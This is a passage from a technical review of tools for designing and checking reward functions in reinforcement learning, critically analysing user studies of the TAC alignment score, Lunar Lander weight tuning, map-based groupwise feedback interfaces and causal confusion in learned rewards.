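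But two of the three options included TAC, so those two would have received most of the votes even if everyone had voted at random. Random voting would have given them nine or more of the eleven votes about 23% of the time, ten or more about 7.5% of the time, and all eleven about 1% of the time. The unanimous vote on ease is therefore good evidence that TAC helped, while the 82% in the abstract is weak evidence.

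### What the plot added to the number

The difference between 0.93 and 0.95 is about one choice out of 44. When participants had the plot as well as TAC, their workload was 0.13 points lower and they took 59 seconds longer. Muslimani and colleagues report no test comparing these two conditions, and they had no condition with the plot but not TAC. Their results are good evidence that TAC helps people choose between two rewards, but they don't show that the plot helps further.

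The study was unlikely to detect any benefit from the plot. Participants with TAC alone made about three mistakes in 44 choices, so a plot that prevented every mistake would have raised the success rate only from 0.93 to 1. Their workload was also already close to the bottom of the scale. Two numbers are usually enough to choose between two rewards. A plot is more useful for finding out what is wrong with a reward, which no participant had to do.

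Nevertheless, when asked which condition they had liked, eight of the eleven participants (73%) named the one with the plot. A common explanation was that the plot gave them an intuitive sense of what a reward favoured, while the score made the decision simple. One wrote that it let them "see exactly which trajectories were aligned vs not". Seven people liked the reward-only condition least, and one found it "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen". Two liked TAC without the plot least, because a single number left out too much detail.

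These opinions matter because practitioners won't use a tool they dislike. But the condition with the plot also gave participants the most information, and people may prefer having more information even when it doesn't change their choice.

The plot may even have distracted some participants. Three people made no mistakes in the reward-only condition and finished it faster than the condition with the plot. Muslimani and colleagues suggest that these participants deliberated longer with the plot because it gave them more to process. An interface could avoid this by showing the score first and the plot only on request, though the study didn't test this.

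### How difficult the choices were

Eleven of the twelve pairs were very unequal. Agents that trained on the worse reward ended up with fewer than two steps without hunger, while agents that trained on the better one averaged between 30 and 52. The remaining pair, listed first in the table of training results, had averages of 39.1 and 30.8. Only this pair resembles the choice between two plausible rewards that a practitioner is likely to face after some tuning. Its results varied so much between agents (the standard deviations were about 39 and 43) that someone who trained one agent on each reward could easily have concluded that the worse reward was better.

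Choosing the reward with the lower number for being hungry but not thirsty also gives the right answer for all twelve pairs. In the eleven unequal pairs, the worse reward has a positive number for that state, and the better reward has zero or a negative number. Three people may have used this rule to choose perfectly without help. An expert in the 2023 study by Booth and colleagues had worked it out, saying that a positive reward for that state "is not the way to go" because the agent would collect it at the water instead of searching for food.

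TAC adds nothing for someone who knows this rule. For everyone else, it took the place of an insight about one game, so the gain from 0.65 to 0.93 may not carry over to other tasks. The gain could well be larger for a reward with many features, where there may be no such rule to find.

Eight of the twelve pairs also included one of two bad rewards, each of which appeared four times. A participant who had seen a low TAC for one of them could have recognised it in a later round and rejected it without any help. The effect on the results depends on the order of the conditions, which the protocol description doesn't mention. If some participants saw TAC before the reward-only rounds, it may have improved their performance in those rounds, and the study would then understate the benefit of TAC. If the reward-only rounds always came first, practice could explain part of the improvement under the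 other conditions. In their 2026 study, Muslimani and colleagues gave each participant only one condition to prevent such carryover.

Two of the eleven participants used an earlier version of the interface. It had slightly different instructions and no chance to play the game, and the researchers later removed one pair of rewards and replaced another. These changes seem too small to explain a rise from 0.65 to 0.93, even though two people are almost a fifth of the group.

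### An expert who agreed with the test

The study used the number of steps without hunger both to produce the expert's ranking and to decide which reward in each pair was better. TAC therefore measured how well a reward agreed with the same standard that determined the right answer.

In two pairs, this almost guaranteed a good score for the better reward. The reward 0, 0, 10, 10 is ten times the task's own measure. The reward −0.5, −0.5, 10, 10 differs from that measure only by a scale factor and an added constant, which can't change the ranking when every run lasts 200 steps. Apart from the effect of discounting, both rewards must rank the twelve runs exactly as the "expert" did, which gives them a TAC of 1.

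The study wasn't entirely circular, however, because TAC came from twelve existing runs in a single, fairly easy layout, while the right answer came from newly trained agents in layouts with varying food and water positions. A reward could rank the twelve runs well and still lead to a bad agent. Since participants with TAC chose correctly 93% of the time, the score must have pointed to the better reward in most pairs. The appendix lists the weights and training results for each pair but not the scores, so it isn't clear whether the few mistakes came from misleading scores or from participants who ignored good ones.

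A human expert's preferences would probably be less reliable. Someone watching twelve clips of an agent on a grid can miscount or change their mind, and may also care about something other than hunger, such as how directly the agent walks. Muslimani and colleagues warn that TAC may mislead practitioners if the stated preferences don't reflect what the expert believes. They couldn't tell from their own study how serious this problem is, because a program had produced the preferences.

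Participants also only chose between two finished rewards, so a guess would have been right half the time. They never corrected a reward. In ordinary work, a practitioner who saw the line for the drinking run climb across the plot could lower the 1.5, redraw the plot and check whether the line had dropped. Any advantage the plot has over a single number should appear in that kind of work. The 2026 paper acknowledges that such a choice on a small grid did not establish whether TAC is useful in realistic reward design. Its own participants could change the weights but had no plot.

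## Pairwise feedback for tuning rewards in Lunar Lander

In 2026, Muslimani and colleagues at Sony AI gave eleven practitioners a hand-written reward function with eight weights to tune. After each change, the practitioners saw the new returns for pairs of clips that an expert had already judged. Six also saw the TAC. None saw a ranking plot, which would have required a complete ranking from the expert.

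All eleven participants used reinforcement learning in academic or professional work and had a master's degree or a PhD. The researchers randomly assigned them to the two groups.

### The task and its eight features

Lunar Lander is a standard simulated task in which the agent steers a small spacecraft onto a pad between two flags. It controls a main engine, which slows the fall, and side engines, which move the lander sideways. A run ends when the lander crashes, leaves the screen or comes to rest. The reward is a weighted sum of eight features:

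| Feature | What it measures at each step | Weight in the task's standard reward |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Change in distance from the pad | −100 |
| Speed | Change in speed | −100 |
| Tilt | Change in angle away from upright | −100 |
| Leg contact | Change in the number of legs on the ground | 10 |
| Side engine | 1 if a side engine is firing | −0.03 |
| Main engine | 1 if the main engine is firing | −0.3 |
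| Crash | 1 if the lander crashes | −100 |
| Safe landing | 1 if the lander lands safely | 100 |

Participants chose their own weights from scratch, which is harder than it looks. The weight for distance should be negative, because the feature measures an increase in distance and a positive weight would reward the lander for flying away. An engine can fire for hundreds of steps, while a crash happens only once, so sensible weights for the two differ greatly in size. No feature records whether the lander touched down on the pad, and a safe landing counts the same anywhere, so a preference for the pad has to come mainly from the weight for distance.

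### What each group saw

The domain expert was one of the researchers, who had watched 148 pairs of video clips and chosen the better clip in each. The clips came from agents trained on different reward functions so that the behaviour would vary. Participants worked in a Jupyter notebook, a web page that can run code. They first read about the task and watched 15 pairs that the researchers had picked at random, since all 148 would have been overwhelming. They then read a description and pseudocode for each feature and started setting weights.

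Whenever a participant changed a weight, the notebook recalculated the return of both clips in every pair. The participant could rewatch the clips and keep changing weights until satisfied. No agent trained during the session, so participants got feedback only on existing clips.

The five people in the control group saw the two returns for each pair, so they could spot discordant pairs themselves. The other six people saw the same returns and the TAC. The study therefore measures what the TAC adds to the returns. Because both groups saw the returns, it can't show whether the returns are useful or whether the TAC would work as well alone.

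The protocol doesn't make clear whether the notebook calculated the score from only the 15 pairs or from all 148. If it used the 15, the control group could have calculated the score themselves. Without ties, each discordant pair lowers TAC by 2/15, so three discordant pairs give a score of 0.6. Counting them once is easy, but the control group changed their weights 50 times on average, so recalculating the score each time would have meant checking 750 pairs. If the notebook used all 148, some of the score's benefit could have come from information about the 133 pairs that participants had never watched.

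### A correction that breaks another pair

An invented example with three of the eight features illustrates the difficulty participants faced. Suppose someone sets the weights to −100 for distance, −0.1 for the main engine and −5 for a crash, and leaves the rest at zero. Without discounting, the changes in distance over a run add up to the total change, so a lander that ends 1.4 units closer to the pad earns 140 for distance. The expert prefers clip A to clip B, and clip C to clip D.

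| Clip | Units closer to the pad | Steps with main engine | Crash | Return with engine weight −0.1 | Return with engine weight −0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: soft landing on the pad | 1.40 | 150 | No | 125 | 134 |
| B: fast drop and crash on the pad | 1.38 | 20 | Yes | 131 | 132.2 |
| C: quick landing near the pad's edge | 1.32 | 100 | No | 122 | 128 |
| D: long hover, then a landing in the centre | 1.40 | 250 | No | 115 | 130 |

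With an engine weight of −0.1, C has a higher return than D, as it should, but the crash in B has a return 6 higher than the soft landing in A. Clip A gains 2 over B for ending slightly closer to the pad and 5 for not crashing, but loses 13 because its engine fires for 130 more steps.

The engine accounts for most of the gap, so reducing its weight to −0.04 puts A ahead of B by 1.8. But it also reduces the penalty for hovering so much that D now leads C by 2. One discordant pair has replaced another, so TAC is unchanged. The reward ranks both pairs correctly only if the engine weight is between about −0.0538 and −0.0533, a range nobody is likely to find by trial and error.

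It would be better to leave the engine weight at −0.1 and change the crash weight from −5 to −20. B's return then falls to 116, below A's 125, while C and D keep their returns because neither crashes. In general, the safest weight to change is that of a feature that differs between the two clips of the discordant pair but is the same within each pair already ranked correctly.

The returns and TAC are useful at different points in tuning. Changing the engine weight to −0.06 shrinks B's lead over A from 6 to 0.8, which is a good reason to keep going, but TAC doesn't change. At −0.04, a participant watching only A and B would think the problem was solved. The unchanged TAC is a sign that another pair is now misranked, but the participant still has to look through the returns to find it.

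### What the participants achieved

To judge each participant's final reward, the researchers trained five agents on it from different random seeds. They took five saved versions of each agent from near the end of training and ran each version five times, for 125 test runs per reward. The landing-pad success rate is the share of these runs in which the lander touched down with at least one leg on the pad.

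The average success rate was 0.63 in the group with TAC (standard error 0.18) and 0.20 in the control group (standard error 0.20). The difference is statistically significant in a one-sided Mann-Whitney test, which compares the order of the results and ignores their size (p = 0.042). The individual results, in order of TAC, look like this:

| Group | TAC of the final reward | Landing-pad success | Weight changes |
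|---|---|---|---|
| With TAC | 0.81 | 0.99 | 89 |
| With TAC | 0.76 | 1.00 | 80 |
| With TAC | 0.75 | 0.60 | 19 |
| With TAC | 0.73 | 0.17 | 55 |
| Control | 0.68 | 0 | 8 |
| Control | 0.64 | 0.99 | 86 |
| With TAC | 0.62 | 1.00 | 5 |
| Control | 0.61 | 0 | 21 |
| With TAC | 0.42 | 0 | 16 |
| Control | 0.41 | 0 | 54 |
| Control | 0.24 | 0 | 79 |

People who could see the score ended with a higher one, averaging 0.68 against 0.52 for those who couldn't. This is unsurprising, but it means they used the score. A success rate of zero doesn't always mean the lander crashed, because safe landings away from the pad also count as failures.

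The reward at the bottom of the table shows how badly tuning can go even when the participant can see returns. After 79 changes, the participant's reward gave 20 for crashing, 5 for each step with a side engine firing, 1 for each step with the main engine firing, and 100 for a safe landing. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, a lander that kept both engines firing for hundreds of steps would collect nearly 600 from the engines alone, so the reward would provide little incentive to land.

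Participants filled in the NASA-TLX straight after tuning, before any agent had trained on their rewards. The group with TAC had a workload score about 30% lower (p = 0.02) and reported less effort, less frustration and a greater feeling of success. That feeling came from the feedback on screen, and a rising score could well make people feel successful whether or not their reward works. The participant who finished with a TAC of 0.42 could not have known that agents trained on that reward would never land on the pad.

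TAC didn't save much labour. Participants with TAC changed their weights 44 times on average, against 50 in the control group, but the number of changes varied widely within both groups. One participant with TAC made 5 changes and another made 89, and both had success rates of about 1. With that much variation, a difference of six changes isn't meaningful. Muslimani and colleagues conclude that manual tuning remains laborious even with TAC.

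### How much eleven people can show

The 125 test runs make each reward's success rate fairly reliable, but the comparison is still between six people and five, and most of the results are close to 0 or 1. The control group's average of 0.20 comes from one person who succeeded and four who failed, so its standard error is as large as the average.

There are 462 ways to divide the eleven success rates into a group of six and a group of five. In 21 of them, or 4.5%, the group of six ranks at least as far ahead as the group with TAC did, which is close to the reported p-value of 0.042. But the test is one-sided, so it counts only divisions that favour TAC. Counting equally lopsided results in both directions doubles the figure to 9%, above the usual 5% threshold. A one-sided test is defensible when the researchers expect an improvement, although a distracting score could have made people perform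 worse.

The result also depends heavily on individuals. If one more person in the control group had reached 0.99 instead of 0, the one-sided figure would be 12%. The size of the benefit is even less certain. The difference between the averages is 0.43 with a standard error of about 0.27, so a rough 95% interval extends from a loss of 0.2 to the largest gain possible. (That calculation isn't well suited to results so close to 0 and 1, but a better one wouldn't make the sample any bigger.)

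Random assignment doesn't guarantee equally skilled groups when there are so few people. In an earlier version of the paper, participants in the group with TAC rated their experience with reward design at 5.8 out of 7, compared with 4.8 in the control group. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in experience, but a test on eleven people could detect only a very large one.

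The study is decent evidence that a summary score helps people who already have the pairwise detail, and the effect is in the same direction as in the 2025 study by Muslimani and colleagues. It doesn't support the claim that TAC triples the success rate, even though 0.63 is about three times 0.20.

### When a higher score went with a worse agent

Across the eleven rewards, a low TAC was a reliable sign of trouble. The three rewards that scored below 0.5 all had a success rate of 0, and the two that scored above 0.75 succeeded almost every time. In between, the score was a poor guide. Six rewards scored between 0.61 and 0.75, and their success rates ranged from 0 to 1. Two of them are surprisingly similar:

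| Weight | Control participant | Participant with TAC |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | −1 | −1 |
| Speed | 0 | 0.1 |
| Tilt | −1 | −0.1 |
| Leg contact | 1 | 1 |
| Side engine | −0.1 | 0 |
| Main engine | −0.1 | 0 |
| Crash | −10 | −10 |
| Safe landing | 10 | 10 |
| **TAC** | **0.68** | **0.62** |
| **Landing-pad success** | **0** | **1.00** |

The reward with the higher TAC never led to a landing on the pad, likely because of its penalty for engine use. Before discounting, firing the main engine for 100 steps subtracts 10 from the return, as much as a safe landing adds. The two rewards also weight speed and tilt differently, and only further training could separate these effects.

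Another participant set every weight to zero except the one for a safe landing, which was 1,000. This reward reached a TAC of 0.73, presumably because the expert usually preferred clips with a safe landing, but its success rate was only 0.17. An agent that starts out flying at random gets no reward until it happens to land safely, so it has very little to learn from. Booth and colleagues say practitioners often replace such rewards for this reason, even when the rewards match the task exactly. TAC compares returns on finished clips, so it doesn't measure how easily an agent can learn from a reward.

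The success rate also depends on the learning algorithm, and the reward with a single weight might have done much better with another one. Wang, Ou and colleagues, in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, criticise TAC because a score built only from pairwise agreement may not separate a very good reward from a moderately good one. The middle of the table fits that criticism, as does the task's standard reward, which has a success rate of 1.00 but a TAC of only 0.62, so it ranks about one pair in five differently from the expert.

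This suggests using TAC to throw out bad rewards and then training agents on the few that remain. Further tuning that raised TAC from 0.62 to 0.68 could easily have made the reward worse.

Neither kind of feedback showed which feature caused a disagreement. One participant in each group finished with a positive weight for distance, so their reward functions rewarded the lander for moving away from the pad. They had made 54 and 16 changes, and both had a success rate of 0. A return is a single total, so a wrong sign on one feature is hard to notice when a large landing bonus still puts most pairs in the right order. If the notebook had split each return into its eight parts, the distance part would have been negative for every lander that approached the pad. Muslimani and colleagues suggest a version of TAC for individual features as future work.

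## Maps of many behaviours for tuning and teaching a reward

Judging trajectories two at a time is slow, and it gives a person little idea of what else the agent can do. Two systems from Aalto University place up to about 200 trajectories on one map, where the user can select and judge whole groups. The first helps the user find weights for a hand-written reward, and the second collects preferences for a learned one. Only the second has been tested with people, in a study with ten participants. Neither map shows the user's ranking beside the reward function's.

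### Finding weights on a map

Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Reward Tuning*, start with a weighted sum of hand-written features and leave the weights for the user to find. To avoid training a new agent for every set of weights, their system first trains a single meta-policy, which takes the weights as an extra input and should then behave like an agent trained on those weights alone. The search is a loop:

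1. The system draws many sets of weights at random from a distribution of candidates.
2. The meta-policy produces one trajectory for each set.
3. The system measures how similar the trajectories are and places them on a map.
4. The user explores the map and picks out a promising region.
5. The system updates the distribution of candidates and draws again.

Once the user has settled on a set of weights, the policy trains further on that reward alone.

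Dynamic time warping measures the distance between two trajectories after stretching or compressing them in time, so two agents that make the same movement at different speeds count as similar. The t-SNE algorithm then turns these distances into the map, a two-dimensional scatterplot with similar behaviours close together. Each point is one behaviour and is linked to the weights that produced it.

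The user drags the mouse over points to select them, and a second plot shows their weights. Like the ranking plot, it is a parallel coordinate plot, but each axis shows one weight, from 0 to 1. If two lines cross in this plot, it only means that one behaviour has a higher value than the other on one weight and a lower value on the next.

The user can open sample videos and charts of the agent's observations, actions and rewards over time. If the user selects several behaviours, each chart shows a band. A narrow band means the behaviours are nearly the same, so a few videos represent them well. The user can also filter the behaviours by value, for example by keeping only runs that end with the torso above a certain height. For a single behaviour, the system can show still frames from any stretch of the run, with the action and reward at each.

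In the paper's worked example, a user wants a simulated two-legged walker to do the splits. The reward has four features: the angle between the thighs, closeness to the ground, straight legs and an upright torso. The map has two clusters. In the larger one, most of the weight is on straight legs and an upright torso, and the videos show the walker toppling over stiffly. In the other, most of the weight is on the thigh angle and closeness to the ground, and the walker at least attempts the splits.

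Some runs in that second cluster end with the torso on the ground and others with bent legs. Both faults are visible in the charts, so the user can filter out those runs without watching every video. The user then inspects the last few behaviours one by one and ends up with weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2.

The user therefore changes the weights indirectly, by keeping some behaviours and rejecting others. The paper gives no formula for turning this choice into new candidates. Its algorithm lists the step only as "Update p(w)", where p(w) is the distribution of weights.

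Seeing weights and behaviour together could have helped in the Lunar Lander study, where two participants' final reward functions rewarded moving away from the pad. But the method needs a meta-policy that performs well for every set of weights the user might want. If poor training makes it perform badly for some of them, the user will reject good weights, as can happen with ordinary rollouts.

### A search that only simulated users have tried

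No participants took part in the evaluation. Shi and colleagues scattered 200 random points on a flat map and chose one as the behaviour that a simulated user wanted. The user's utility for any other point fell with its distance from that target. They compared four ways of searching:

- **Map:** the user picks whichever of two clusters has the higher average utility, then splits it into two and picks again until one point is left.
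- **Pairwise comparison:** the user picks the better of two points, and the winner meets a new point in the next query.
- **Ranking:** the user adds one new point at a time to a growing ranking.
- **Clustering:** the user picks the best point and sorts the rest into groups of similar utility.

They also used two models of human error. In the "noisy" model, the user can't tell two options apart if their values are too close. In the Boltzmann model, the user is more likely to pick an option the better it is, but sometimes picks a worse one. A utility of 1 means the search found the target exactly.

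| Method | Average utility with the noisy model | Average utility with the Boltzmann model |
|---|---|---|
| Map | 0.954 | 0.972 |
| Clustering | 0.934 | 0.919 |
| Ranking | 0.932 | 0.914 |
| Pairwise comparison | 0.929 | 0.904 |

After about 15 queries, the remaining distance to the target was 0.046 with the map versus 0.071 with pairwise comparison in the first model, and 0.028 versus 0.096 in the second.

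Shi and colleagues conclude that their approach takes less effort, but their simulation counted queries, and some queries take much more work than others. Halving 200 points until one is left takes about eight choices, while 15 pairwise queries show at most 16 of the points. However, the first choice on the map requires knowing the average value of two clusters of perhaps 100 behaviours each. A person would have to watch quite a few videos to make that choice, but the simulation counted it as one query, the same as comparing two clips.

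The simulated map was also perfect by design, because utility depended only on distance across it. The simulation included no agent, video or reward function. On a real map, two neighbouring behaviours could differ in the respect that the user cares about.

The paper acknowledges that users need some skill in visual analysis, and that teaching it could take longer than ordinary pairwise comparison. It gives decent evidence that searching by cluster is efficient when the clusters are good and the user can judge them at a glance. It is still unclear whether a practitioner would find better weights this way.

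### Comparing groups for a learned reward

Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) used no hand-written features in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained a reward model on a person's preferences in the standard way, except that the person compared groups of one-second clips.

They replaced the scatterplot with a tree. The system again measures the distance between clips with dynamic time warping, then uses hierarchical clustering, which starts with every clip on its own and repeatedly merges the closest groups. The tree contains ready-made groups of every size, so the user doesn't have to decide where each cluster begins and ends, as they would on a scatterplot. In ten runs on a task with a known reward, reward also varied less within the tree's groups than within groups from a t-SNE map (p = 0.0016). This is a reason to doubt the perfect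 map in the 2024 simulation.

The tree appears as a set of rings. Each segment of the innermost ring is one clip, and each segment further out is a group of the segments inside it. Clicking an outer segment selects all its clips. A second view plays the two selected groups side by side, and the user can remove clips or move them between the groups before choosing the group that is closer to the desired behaviour.

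Curved lines through the empty centre connect individual clips. Coloured lines mark comparisons the user has already made, with a colour gradient from the preferred clip to the other one. Grey lines mark comparisons the system suggests.

### How one judgement becomes several labels

A reward model trains on pairs of clips, so the system converts each group judgement into pairs. It samples as many pairs as there are clips in the larger of the two groups, and every clip appears in at least one pair.

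Suppose the user wants a one-legged robot to move to the right, and is comparing these two invented groups:

| Clip | Group | Distance moved to the right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 |
| B | 1 | 0.7 |
| C | 1 | 0.2 |
| D | 2 | 0.4 |
| E | 2 | 0.1 |

The user prefers group 1, which is reasonable because its clips average 0.6 and those in group 2 average 0.25. The system might then produce the labels A over D, B over E and C over D. The last label is wrong because D moved twice as far as C. The user never compared those two clips, but training will still raise the predicted return of C relative to D.

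The system could also have paired C with E, and all three labels would then have been right. If it samples evenly, it pairs C with D half the time, so on average one label in six is wrong. An earlier system, CLRVis, used every possible pair between the groups. Here that would give six labels, one of them always wrong, so the average error rate would be the same. Kompatscher and colleagues chose to sample fewer pairs because, when they tried using all of them, agents often got stuck with mediocre behaviour that small changes couldn't improve.

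The user can prevent the error by editing the groups first. Removing C leaves two labels, both correct. Moving C to group 2 instead gives three correct labels, because A and B moved further than all the other clips.

Comparing groups can also reduce errors, because misjudging one clip matters less when it is one of several. Groups may therefore produce more or fewer wrong labels than pairs, depending on how alike the clips in each group are.

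### Suggesting the next comparison

A set of 200 clips contains 19,900 pairs, so the user can compare only a small share of them, and obvious comparisons alone aren't enough. In their preprint, Kompatscher and colleagues imagine teaching a robot to walk. Early on, most clips show it falling. If the user says only that standing is better than lying down, the robot will learn to stand still. The user also needs to make less obvious comparisons, such as between crawling forward and lying still.

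To find informative comparisons, the system trains three small reward models from different random starting points. Where their predictions differ widely, another human judgement is probably useful. The score for a pair of groups is:

s = v_between / (r × v_within + ε)

- v_between is the average variance among the three models' predictions for pairs with one clip from each group.
- v_within is the same average for pairs inside a group.
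- r is the size of the larger group divided by the size of the smaller.
- ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

For example, with a variance of 0.06 between groups and 0.02 within them, a pair of groups with three and two clips scores 0.06 / (1.5 × 0.02) = 2. With the same variances, a pair with six and two clips scores 1. The system suggests the pair with the highest score, so it favours groups of similar size whose clips the models already order consistently.

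After each round of feedback, the system retrains the reward models, trains the agent on them, and builds a new map from the agent's latest behaviour. The researchers used the interface themselves to teach three movements that had no existing reward function. A simulated cheetah learned to stand up (601 preferences), a walker learned the splits (616), and a hopping robot learned a double backflip (1,032). Each movement took between 34 and 40 minutes of human time. Unlike in the 2024 example, teaching the splits required no feature for the angle between the thighs.

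### Results with simulated users

Kompatscher and colleagues trained agents on six simulated tasks, with five random seeds for each. One simulated user compared pairs that the system suggested, another compared groups that the system suggested, and a third chose groups by exploring. The simulated users judged clips by the task's true reward plus some noise. These are the average final rewards, where higher is always better:

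| Task | Suggested pairs | Suggested groups | Groups chosen by exploring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,221 | 1,754 | 2,053 |
| HalfCheetah | 579 | 1,372 | 1,269 |
| Walker | 92 | 118 | 603 |
| Reacher | −280 | −239 | −202 |
| MountainCar | 18,059 | 18,363 | 18,259 |
| GridWorld | 762 | 712 | 770 |

Exploring did better than pairwise comparison on every task, though by only about 1% on MountainCar and GridWorld. With all six tasks on a common scale, its reported advantage was 69.3% (p = 0.009). Suggested groups had an advantage of 41.3%, which wasn't statistically significant.

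The 69.3%, which also appears in the abstract, most likely means a gain of 0.69 on the common scale, rather than 69% more reward. That scale sets the middle half of the results to run from 0 to 1. The reported advantage of exploring over suggested groups is 28.0%, and 41.3 + 28.0 = 69.3, as expected for differences on a single scale. If the figures were relative increases, the advantage would be about 20% (1.693 / 1.413).

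Group comparisons also produced more labels. Pairwise comparison gave 400 on average, exploring 690 and suggested groups 1,209. When the researchers gave all three methods the same number of labels, suggested groups did worse than pairs (averaging about 0 against 0.58 on the common scale, p = 0.035). Exploring still had the highest average, at 0.92, but its lead over pairs was no longer significant (p = 0.08). A label from a suggested group seems to be less useful than one from a suggested pair, and the benefit of suggested groups seems to come from having more labels.

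The simulated explorer also had two advantages over a person. It chose groups by their true average return, which someone looking at the map can only estimate from videos. It also skipped comparisons where the two groups' rewards overlapped too much, which would exclude many groups with a misplaced clip like C.

### Ten people and a hopping robot

The user study had ten participants, all of whom used reinforcement learning in their daily work. Each taught the hopping robot to move to the right, spending 21 minutes giving feedback with the map and 21 minutes with ordinary pairwise comparison. The order varied between participants.

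The researchers told participants to prefer whichever robot moved further to the right and to use height as a tiebreaker. They also asked participants to follow the system's suggestions about two-thirds of the time when using the map.

| | Pairwise comparison | Map and groups |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of labels | 204 | 381 |
| Wrong labels, by the task's true reward | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average reward of the trained agent | 648 | 1,043 |

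Nine of the ten participants produced more labels with the map, and the average rose by 86.7%, to 381. One participant went from 202 to 584, while the tenth dropped slightly, from 235 to 226. However, one decision about two groups of four clips counts as four labels, so more labels doesn't necessarily mean more decisions. If groups had averaged four clips, 381 labels would represent about 95 decisions, fewer than half the number people made with pairs.

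The lower error rate is encouraging, since groups could easily have made errors more common. For an average participant, however, the reward model received more wrong labels with groups than without (roughly 41 against 26), along with more correct ones (about 340 against 178). Kompatscher and colleagues report no significance test for the error rates, and they call for more research into when groups reduce errors and when they increase them.

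The average reward was 61% higher with the map, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Seven of the ten participants trained a better agent with the map, and if the two tools were equally good, the map would do at least that well about 17% of the time. The four best agents all came from sessions with the map, but some participants gave more labels with the map and still trained a worse agent.

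*Better AI models by incorporating user feedback into training*, a news article from the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI), says that agents performed "up to 60% better" with the map. That figure is roughly the difference between the averages, not an upper limit. The article also mentions that the number of test subjects was limited.

Participants rated the map as more efficient and more useful, but harder to use. They liked seeing where clips came from and which ones they had already compared. The participant who trained the best agent still found the map "more cognitively demanding" than pairs. In the studies by Muslimani and colleagues, however, TAC lowered people's workload. One reason may be that TAC summarises judgements an expert has already made, while users of the map must make new ones and decide where to look.

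The researchers recommend fewer than 200 clips per round and well-trained, attentive users. They also note that the rings show nothing about a group until the user selects it. One participant suggested showing a preview of each clip when the mouse passes over it.

### Adding the reward function's ranking

*Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) offers a framework for comparing such interfaces. Danqing Shi, who worked on both systems, divides the process into five stages: sampling outputs from the AI system, turning them into a visual form, displaying them interactively, letting a person analyse them, and collecting feedback. The paper applies these stages to six interfaces, including the groupwise one. The work involved no participants.

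Its account of the groupwise system differs from the original study. It says that the clusters came from t-SNE, which Kompatscher and colleagues had tried and rejected. It also says that the display reduces cognitive load, although some participants said the opposite.

The framework still helps locate what is missing. In all six interfaces, feedback becomes comparisons for training. None of the five stages shows people what the reward model has learned from their feedback, so they see its effect only in the next batch of outputs.

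Similarly, the 2024 system has no user ranking to compare with the reward function's. Its charts include rewards over time, but the user never puts behaviours in order. Filtering can also hide a fault in the reward function. In the splits example, the user removed runs in which the walker fell over, but removing them doesn't test whether the chosen reward function ranks a fall below proper splits. The policy then trains further on that reward, so a wrong ranking could affect what it learns.

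We can check two invented poses with the paper's formulas. In both, the legs are straight and the thighs are 2.5 radians apart. In the clean splits, the torso is upright at a height of 0.4, while the fallen walker's torso is at a height of 0.1 and tilted by 1.5 radians.

| Pose | Thigh angle | Closeness to ground | Straight legs | Upright torso | Reward with the final weights | Reward with half the torso weight |
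|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean splits | 2.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Fallen over | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0 | −1.5 | 0.72 | 0.87 |

With the final weights, the clean splits earn only 0.02 more per step than the fall, because the fallen walker gets a higher reward for being close to the ground. With half the weight on an upright torso, the fall earns more. The reward function would then rank this pair differently from the user, and the map would not show the disagreement.

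To show such disagreements, the system could ask the user to rank a dozen behaviours from different parts of the map, including some that the filters removed. It could then compute their returns under one set of weights and draw a ranking plot. This would need no further training, since the system already has the trajectories. The plot could update whenever the user changed a weight.

The groupwise system already records preferences, but it shows them without the learned reward's ranking. The coloured lines show the user's past choices, and the grey lines show where the three reward models disagree. Kompatscher and colleagues left out the predicted rewards to avoid influencing the user's choices.

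A small change would show the conflicts. After each round of training, the system could compare the predicted returns for every labelled pair and highlight the coloured lines where they contradict the label. Suppose the reward model had learned from other comparisons that moving further is better, and so ranked D above C despite the wrong label. The user could click the highlighted line, watch both clips and withdraw the label. If the label was right, the user would know where the model needed more comparisons.

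Such a display should distinguish pairs the user compared directly from pairs the system derived from groups, because a conflict over a derived pair may not reflect the user's beliefs. The display would also miss errors that the model has already learned to reproduce. To catch those, the system could keep some directly judged pairs out of training and compute TAC on them alone. Showing the predictions only after the user has answered would keep them from influencing that answer, though they could still affect later ones.

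## Verification tests and decision trees for finding faults in a learned reward

Highlighting the preferences that a learned reward contradicts can miss faults, because the reward can agree with nearly every preference, including ones not used in training, and still depend on the wrong feature. Two designs are meant to expose this kind of fault in the reward function itself. In the first, a tester checks which features the reward depends on. In the second, the learned reward is a decision tree small enough for a person to read. The researchers report no tests of either design with people.

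### Right rankings for the wrong reason

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks on 52,326 preferences, which a program derived from each task's true reward. For one task, bringing a spoon to a person's mouth, the learned reward ranked 97.6% of unseen pairs correctly, which is a TAC of about 0.95 if there are no ties. But an agent trained on this reward succeeded only 60% of the time, compared with 99% for an agent trained on the true reward.

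This happened because nearly all the trajectories approached the mouth from the front. From there, moving closer to the mouth and moving towards the back of the head are the same movement. The model learned to reward the second, so a spoon behind the head received a higher reward than a spoon in the mouth. The model gave the failing agent an average return of 277 and the good agent 124. This is a serious disagreement with the expert, but a ranking plot could not have shown it until an agent had trained on the reward and produced the behaviour.

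Agents trained on the learned reward did worse on the other two tasks, reaching a target 10% of the time instead of 83% and scratching an itch 1% of the time instead of 97%. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes the same problem in reward models for language models, where the irrelevant feature may be response length.

Agreement with the data can even be perfect. Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023), in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, give the example of a self-driving car that learns from trips on which dogs always appear with a person. In a simplified version, every person also has a dog, and three possible reward functions each subtract 1 for a stop. They differ only in the penalties for driving on:

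| Penalties for driving on | Stops for a person with a dog | Drives on at one such pair | Drives on at two | Drives on at a dog alone | Drives on at a person alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 10, dog 0 | −1 | −10 | −20 | 0 | −10 |
| Person 0, dog 10 | −1 | −10 | −20 | −10 | 0 |
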